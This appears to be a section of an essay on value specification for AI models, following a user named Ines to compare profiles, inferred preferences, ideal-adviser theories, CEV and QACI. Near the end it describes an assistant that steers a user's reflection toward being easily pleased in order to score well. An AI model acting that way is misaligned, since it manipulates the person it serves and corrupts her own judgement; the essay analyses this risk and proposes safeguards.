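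The model's internal inference that Ines is easily discouraged lacks the authority of a profile entry she has endorsed. She never adopted the inference, and she can't reject it because she can't see it. It may well be more accurate than her profile, but its accuracy is the only reason to act on it, so if it is false there is no reason left. An entry she endorsed may still express how she has decided to be treated, even if it is false.

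She apologized out of habit, to be polite, or because she was nervous, not to tell the assistant how to treat her. So although her apologies are as much hers as her profile is, they are only evidence about her, as is anything the assistant infers from them. That evidence can give the assistant a reason to ask whether a profile entry still holds, but it doesn't justify overruling the entry without telling her.

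A hard case remains if the inference is right, Ines knowingly endorsed the line about bluntness, and she has now abandoned three essays after blunt comments. Following the line respects her decision but may be undermining what she cares about most. The assistant can tell her about the three essays and ask whether she wants to keep the line, which at least gives the evidence to the person with the authority to decide. She might say yes out of pride. Under ideal-adviser theories in ethics, the standard would then be the advice a better-informed version of herself would give her, rather than her answer. Neither her profile nor the model's inference was designed to record that advice.

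## From a profile to a person's idealized preferences

If Ines keeps the line about blunt criticism after hearing about the three abandoned essays, she may be right, or just too proud to change it. To find out which, the assistant would need to know her idealized preferences. Philosophers have studied such preferences since at least the 1870s, mostly to define what is good for a person.

### Advice from a better-informed self

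One simple theory is that something is good for a person if they would want it with full information. This handles the case of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, since they would not want it if they knew what it was. But *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post that applies such theories to AI, describes a case the theory gets wrong. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would not want to look it up because they would already know.

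In "Moral Realism" (1986, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, 2003), Railton avoids this problem by asking the informed version for advice. He imagines a version of a person A, A+, who has unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, psychology, history and circumstances. What is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's position.

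In Railton's example, Lonnie is ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would give that advice. If Railton is right, an AI could learn a good deal about someone's interests by studying such facts, without simulating an ideal adviser.

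People can also learn what is good for them by accident. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then sees a familiar 7-Up sign, drinks several bottles and wakes up feeling much better. After a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton expects this sort of feedback to make people better judges of their own interests than outsiders, other things being equal. But he also thinks the feedback is unreliable, and that people often live a normal life without recognizing some of their most fundamental interests.

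### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a related idea as the goal for an extremely powerful AI acting on behalf of all humanity. Its simplest example involves one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

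Harder cases require extrapolation. A person's extrapolated volition is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had grown up further in the company of others. "Coherent" extrapolated volition is where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, so coherence matters less to an assistant that serves only Ines. The company of others still matters because people change through talking to each other, and Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate someone who makes every decision alone in a padded cell.

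He suggests three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, and it would be wide if Ines's view of blunt criticism depended on which editor she happened to meet next year. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as there would be if blunt comments made her long for kindness and kind ones made her feel patronized. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. It is short if she would readily agree once she heard the reason, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible.

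Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should extrapolate only a short distance from what those friends want now, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that.

He proposes different precautions for a powerful AI. It should be much slower to act on a "yes" from someone's distant future self than on a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI can leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down, but it shouldn't guess.

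An assistant could easily adopt the same rules. If it expects Ines to regret deleting a year of notes, it can warn her even if its evidence is fairly weak. It should need far stronger evidence to rewrite her essays in a style it expects her to love in ten years. If it is unsure, it can ask her.

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that might have a complete readout of a person's brain, which is far more information than a page of profile entries. He also declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it. But an extrapolation can be useful without being perfect. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that a theory of what *makes* something good for a person has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a method for *finding out* what is good for them only has to be accurate enough for its purpose.

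### Whether the adviser has a standpoint, and any authority

The philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to ideal-adviser theories in 1994. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* examines whether they also apply to extrapolating one person's volition. One objection is that a person has too many ideal advisers. Ines's outlook at 30 will differ from her outlook at 50, so idealizing her at each age produces two advisers who may disagree, and preferring either seems arbitrary.

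Two more objections concern experience. Sobel argues that nobody can properly judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to live another with an open mind. The adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a quiet life after a hundred exciting ones is very different from living it, so the adviser might misjudge it, and the process might also drive the adviser mad.

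Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser used to perfection might decide that the real Ines would be better off dead, much as a healthy person might think they would be better off dead than living with a severe brain injury. That judgement would reflect the contrast with the adviser's own condition, and might be wrong about how good Ines's life is.

The post responds to most of this by proposing a parliament, an idea it takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Ines, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and they vote and trade until they reach a decision. No version has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia, and the voting combines the many voices. However, no member can compare all the lives, and someone has to choose the members. If most of the paths drove Ines insane, a random selection would produce an insane parliament.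 Simulations detailed enough to be reliable might also be people to whom we have moral obligations.

The parliament doesn't clearly help with the "better off dead" objection. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky traces that problem to people judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, with losses weighing about twice as much as gains. Such judgements are already inconsistent, so any extrapolation would have to replace them with judgements of the outcomes themselves. An adviser built this way wouldn't see an ordinary life as a terrible loss.

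Connie Rosati (1995), who calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, raises an objection that is harder to answer. She argues that Ines may have no reason to care what her adviser wants. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and an adviser with empathy would want her to stop. But if the person has no empathy herself, the advice may move her no more than the cravings of an imaginary self who loves chocolate would move someone who hates it.

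Rosati also doubts that the adviser could have a single point of view. Unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream, choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of cheerful obliviousness changes a person's tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to take on two personalities in turn, and might then have no personality of their own from which to prefer one life. Ines faces a milder version of this problem. She could toughen up and write for publication, or stay as she is and write for a few friends, and either life might make her someone who prefers it.

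Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply to *full* information. Rosati might accept a standard based on everything Ines is capable of knowing. Rosati's own test for what a person can care about uses "ordinary optimal conditions", in which the person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

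This weaker standard has a large practical advantage for an assistant because Ines can meet it. On a calm Sunday, she can review a year's worth of comments and the drafts that followed them, and decide what she thinks. She might still get it wrong, but she would be the one deciding, and nobody would have to guess what she would say. Unlimited knowledge might correct more of her mistakes, but neither she nor the AI could recognize the resulting adviser as her.

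### A description that fits and a link that holds

Whichever standard of reflection the assistant uses, the profile has to identify the right person. Philosophers of language have studied two ways words can pick someone out.

In 1966 Keith Donnellan pointed out that people use descriptions such as "the man drinking a martini" in two ways. At a party, someone might nod towards a man with a cocktail glass and ask, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Even if the glass contains water, the question is about that man. Donnellan calls this a *referential* use. Now suppose the chairman of a teetotallers' society hears that somebody at its annual party is drinking a martini, and asks the same question. He has nobody particular in mind and is asking about whoever fits the description, so if nobody is drinking a martini, his question is about no one. Donnellan calls this an *attributive* use.

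Saul Kripke made a similar point about names in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*. The only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If an unknown man called Schmidt had really done the work and Gödel had stolen it, that description would fit Schmidt, but people who used the name "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel. They got the name from other speakers, who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to when Gödel was named, so it refers to him even if everything they believe about him is wrong.

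A profile can work as a description or as a link. Used as a description, Ines's profile picks out whoever fits its entries. If it portrays a thick-skinned essayist and she isn't one, an assistant that serves whoever fits the profile is serving someone else, as in the Schmidt case. Used as a link, the profile picks out Ines because it is hers, through her account and her history with the product. Its false entries are then mistakes about her, and she can correct them.

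The text is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the system does when Ines contradicts the text. Suppose she tells the assistant, calmly and after some thought, that the entry about bluntness no longer holds. The assistant is using the file as a description if it treats her remark as a lapse from the "real" preference recorded there, and as a link if it updates the file because she is the authority on what the file is about.

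A link to Ines specifies whose values the assistant should serve. It isn't yet a pointer to those values, because it doesn't specify whether the assistant should go by her words, her habits or her considered view.

### Four roles for a profile

A profile can play four roles in leading an assistant to what Ines would want on reflection. It can define the target, provide evidence about it, limit what the assistant may do, or serve as an index that identifies whose reflection counts. To compare these roles, let $d$ be the profile, $v$ a possible account of what she would want on reflection, and $U_v(a)$ how well an action $a$ serves that account. On reflection, Ines might stand by the profile's line about bluntness or drop it.

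As a *definition*, the profile is the target, and the assistant picks the action with the highest $U_d(a)$. If Ines would stand by the line, she gets the bluntness she wants. But she also cares about many things she never wrote down, and a definition gives them no weight. Yudkowsky makes this objection to giving an AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so an AI that served ten of them perfectly would override the rest. And if Ines would drop the line, the assistant can't discover the problem, because it treats the profile as correct by definition.

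As *evidence*, the profile makes some accounts of her values more likely than others. The assistant weighs it against everything else it knows, $x$, and picks the action that maximizes

$$\sum_v P(v \mid d, x)\,U_v(a).$$

In an invented example, an assistant starts with a 50% probability that Ines would want bluntness on reflection. People who would want it are four times as likely to write the line in her profile, so reading that line raises the probability to 80%. Ines then abandons three essays, which is eight times as likely for people who would not want bluntness. The odds that she would want it are now four to eight, so the probability falls to 33%.

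This lets the assistant get the right answer whether Ines would keep the line or drop it, if its estimates are good. It also lets the assistant set aside an entry she still endorses, without telling her, whenever the other evidence is strong enough. If the assistant wrote the entry from the same messages it now counts as further evidence, it will count those messages twice.

As a *limit*, the profile restricts which actions the assistant may consider, while the aim comes from elsewhere. The assistant uses the same sum but searches only the permitted set, $A_d$. Ines's line might then mean that the assistant must never hide a draft's worst problem, however it phrases the rest. This works well if Ines wrote the line to guard against her weaker moments, because an apologetic late-night message wouldn't override it. If she would instead drop the line, the limit does some harm, though less than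 a definition would, because the assistant can still be kind within it. She would also need a way to lift the limit, perhaps with a day's delay so that she can't do so in a bad mood.

The limits a user sets are most useful when the assistant's estimate of her reflective view might be badly wrong. An instruction such as "Ask me before you send anything" protects her from such errors even though it doesn't describe her values. But because a limit doesn't describe her values, it is a poor guide to the many choices it permits.

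As an *index*, the profile identifies Ines as the person whose reflection counts. The target is $R(\text{Ines})$, where $R$ is some process of reflection. It includes the line if and only if she would stand by it after $R$, so the index gives the right target even if every entry in the profile is false. But the assistant can't use the index to decide what to write about tonight's draft, because nobody has carried out $R$.

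One profile can mix these roles. "Has published two essays" is evidence, "ask before sending mail" is a limit, and the profile's account is an index. Products could let users mark which entries are limits, so that the model doesn't treat a firm rule as more evidence to weigh.

### Finding a person through a file

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, has proposed a way to make an index precise enough for a mathematical goal. Her *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, identifies two pieces of data, a question and an answer, and relies on the person who answered the question without describing them.

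Suppose Ines opens a file on her computer that contains a long string of random bits, spends a day at her desk, and saves a second file. The first file stands in for a question, and the second is the answer. The AI's goal depends on what the second file would have contained if the first had held a real question instead, such as "What sort of comments do you want on your drafts, and why?" The random bits make the first file easy to tell apart from everything else in the world, because a string of 1,000 random bits has about $10^{301}$ possible values and the same string is very unlikely to turn up elsewhere by chance.

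In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the calculation starts by splitting a world into the question $q$ and everything else, $r$. It puts a new question $q'$ in place of $q$, lets events run their course, and extracts the answer in the same way as in the real world:

$$a' = \text{extract}\big(\text{run}(r, q')\big).$$

In principle, this works equally well whether Ines would support her profile entry or overturn it. Her answer could also include new questions to ask her, so many such days could add up to a long period of reflection. Leake's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* accordingly lists QACI as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition.

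Finding the file is a serious difficulty, which Leake calls the blob location problem. In physical terms, a file is a pattern of charge on a disk, and there are countless ways to read a string of bits out of a complete description of the world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* concedes that an extraction method that works in one world would, in the vast majority of cases, return "garbage" in arbitrary other worlds. The hope is that a method that finds the question correctly will also find the answer often enough to outweigh the noise.

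Leake and Persson later wrote the proposal out as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, and they believe they have filled in most of the critical details. Even a finished formula would need an AI that can pursue a given formal goal. Orthogonal, the organization behind QACI, treats designing that AI as a separate task.

If a backup service duplicates Ines's file, its contents still identify the string but no longer identify one place or one person. Someone could also give the string to another person and have them write an answer. QACI changes the question but leaves everything else about that day as it was, so if Ines had slept badly, the Ines who answers would have slept badly too. Good conditions for reflection therefore have to be arranged beforehand, in the real world.

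An ordinary assistant doesn't need to find Ines from a description of all physics, because her account number already identifies her. But QACI highlights the question of where a profile's text comes from. If an AI traced each entry to its author, many entries in today's products would lead to the model that wrote them rather than to Ines. Her account therefore identifies her better than the text does, as long as nobody else uses the account.

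### What Ines can't put into words

The best case for relying on a model's internal representation starts from the fact that people can't write down everything that matters about them. Ellis and Huang's subjects wrote instructions that left out information they could have put into text, and Lonnie came to want clear drinks without any idea that he had been dehydrated. Ines could easily have a pattern that she has never noticed and so can't put in her profile. Perhaps she revises a draft the same evening when the comments open with a question, but leaves it for weeks when they open with a verdict, even a kind one.

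A model that has read dozens of these exchanges might pick up the pattern, and its activations can encode it even if there is no word for it. They can also encode degrees of confidence, which people rarely include in a profile, and they change as soon as Ines writes something new. If part of what she would want on reflection already shows in how she behaves at her best, a representation built from her behaviour could contain clues to it that no written profile has.

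The objection is that such a representation encodes what the model has inferred about Ines, and training determines which inferences are useful. Encoding that praise will please her tonight helps the model predict text and give answers that people favour, but encoding what she would want after a month's thought helps only if it affects what she writes or approves of now. Similarly, an accurate model of the person reaching for the bleach predicts that they will drink it.

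A defender can reply that a language model has probably learned a good deal about how people's views change, because memoirs and advice columns are full of people who are grateful for hard truths or sorry they listened to them. The model could combine this with what it knows about Ines to estimate her reflective view. That is a reasonable hope, but even if the model can make this estimate when asked, it doesn't follow that the representation guiding tonight's comments already contains it.

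Researchers could look for that result with the same two tests they use for other read-outs. Both tests concern the model's estimate, and neither can show that the estimate is right about Ines, because she hasn't done the reflecting, so there is nothing to compare it with.

Ines's messages cause the representation, but the assistant's comments suit whoever the representation describes. If it describes a fragile beginner and Ines isn't one, the comments will still suit a fragile beginner, and nothing in the activations marks the difference. The representation therefore works like a description in Donnellan's attributive use, which applies to whoever fits it. It can be rich evidence about Ines, but when it is wrong, only something outside it, such as her account and her objections, can make the comments suit her.

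### When the model does the extrapolating

If a model works out what Ines would want on reflection, the model's concepts determine what the words in her profile mean. In his comment on the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky outlines a basic procedure in which the AI builds an accurate model of how the person decides, separates what they ultimately value from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its own better ones, and runs the decision again. This works in the bleach example because the person and the AI both know what water is, and the person was mistaken only about what was in the glass.

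Values don't always translate so easily into a model's concepts, which is the pointers problem again. *The Pointers Problem* asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. Suppose Ines writes in her profile that she wants to find her true voice as a writer. The model might interpret this as a consistent style, originality, or confidence, and each would lead to different comments on her drafts. She may mean none of these, or there may be no such thing as a true voice to find. If the model settles the question without telling her, the conclusion it reports about her values will depend on its own definition of "true voice".

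"Reflection" also needs interpreting. Yudkowsky observes that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, and he doesn't want an extrapolation to count that as a reason to give him any. So whoever performs the extrapolation has to decide which changes of mind are improvements and which are damage. The answer is obvious with heroin, but a year at a competitive writing school might make Ines value harsh criticism, and it is much less clear whether that year would have educated her or just hardened her. A model has to judge this by some standard, probably one learned from other people's writing. Where it has little information about her, it may fill the gaps with assumptions about a default user, and extrapolate somebody more typical than Ines.

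Philosophers haven't agreed on a procedure that the model could follow. According to Loeb (1995), Richard Brandt counted desires as rational if they would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. Yudkowsky's extrapolation adds the person's wish to be a better person, which criticism by facts alone might leave out.

Letting Ines choose the procedure gives her present views about reflection special authority, though they may be as confused as her other views. Letting an idealized Ines choose is circular, because someone must already have decided how to idealize her. Her approval afterwards wouldn't settle the choice either, because the person a procedure produced would tend to approve of it, whether it had made her love harsh criticism or unable to bear it. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers have to choose the starting procedure for an AI,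 and that different starting points might lead to different stable results.

A product could at least measure how much the answer depends on the model. It could give several models the same profile and history, ask each what Ines would want on reflection, and compare the answers. If they disagreed, that would be a form of spread and a reason to ask her. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it might seem, because the models probably learned from much of the same text.

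### When the person does the reflecting

Ines can also do the reflecting herself and revise the profile as she goes. The profile then records the latest results of reflection that actually happened, and its words mean what she means by them.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method that gives people more structure for stating their values than a blank page does. A chatbot asks a person how an AI should handle a difficult request, then asks what lies behind the answer. The questions are meant to get past slogans and rules to what the person pays attention to when acting on the value. The chatbot's questions lead to a *values card* with a title, a short description and a list of things to attend to. Participants also judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one card's value to another's, and the researchers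 combine these judgements into a "moral graph".

Five hundred Americans tried the method on three divisive questions, including how to advise someone who is considering an abortion. At the time, 89% felt that the process had represented them well. That is encouraging for a method intended to gather values from a whole population, but it doesn't show that they would have endorsed their cards a year later, or that an AI with the cards would have treated them as they wished. The chatbot also drafts the cards, which raises the earlier problem that people often accept opinions they don't hold.

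A card for Ines might be titled "Arguments that hold up" and list moments when she sees for herself why an argument fails, and sentences she is still proud of a week later. This is more useful to the assistant than "I want blunt criticism", because it includes the reason she wants bluntness. If blunt comments lead her to abandon her drafts, the assistant can point out that they aren't serving that purpose and ask her about it. The moral graph would also need to be adapted for one person, so that Ines, rather than a crowd, judges whether moving from one of her cards to another has made her wiser.

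Profiles of this kind become outdated if she doesn't revisit them. The assistant could ask her about an entry when something relevant has happened, such as a third abandoned draft, and keep the earlier versions with their dates. If it asked every day, she would soon click through without reading, and the profile would start to follow her moods.

Lock-in is harder to notice. Lonnie learned what was good for him because he happened to try something other than milk. An assistant with "likes milk when ill" on file would have brought him milk every time, and he might never have found out. Similarly, if Ines gets only blunt comments, she will have no experience of the alternative to reflect on. The assistant could occasionally offer her comments written in a different style and tell her that it is doing so. Yudkowsky had a similar worry on a larger scale, and didn't want an AI's first design to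 include steps that people couldn't later reverse.

The assistant can also steer her. It chooses when to raise an entry, which of her drafts to use as examples, and how to word the card. Each choice could be sensible on its own, but together they could lead her towards the values that are easiest for the assistant to satisfy. If her reflection depends on the assistant's prompts $m$, the result is $R(\text{Ines}, m)$, and an assistant that scores well whenever she is satisfied has an incentive to pick the $m$ that leaves her easily pleased. It could do this without deceiving her, just by repeatedly asking about the evenings when praise felt good.

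Developers can reduce this risk by separating the two jobs, so that the system that helps Ines reflect gains nothing from what she concludes. They can also have it show her the strongest evidence for and against an entry. Ines can also do some of her thinking without an assistant. She could reread the year's comments next to the drafts that followed, talk them over with a friend who also writes, and then edit the profile.
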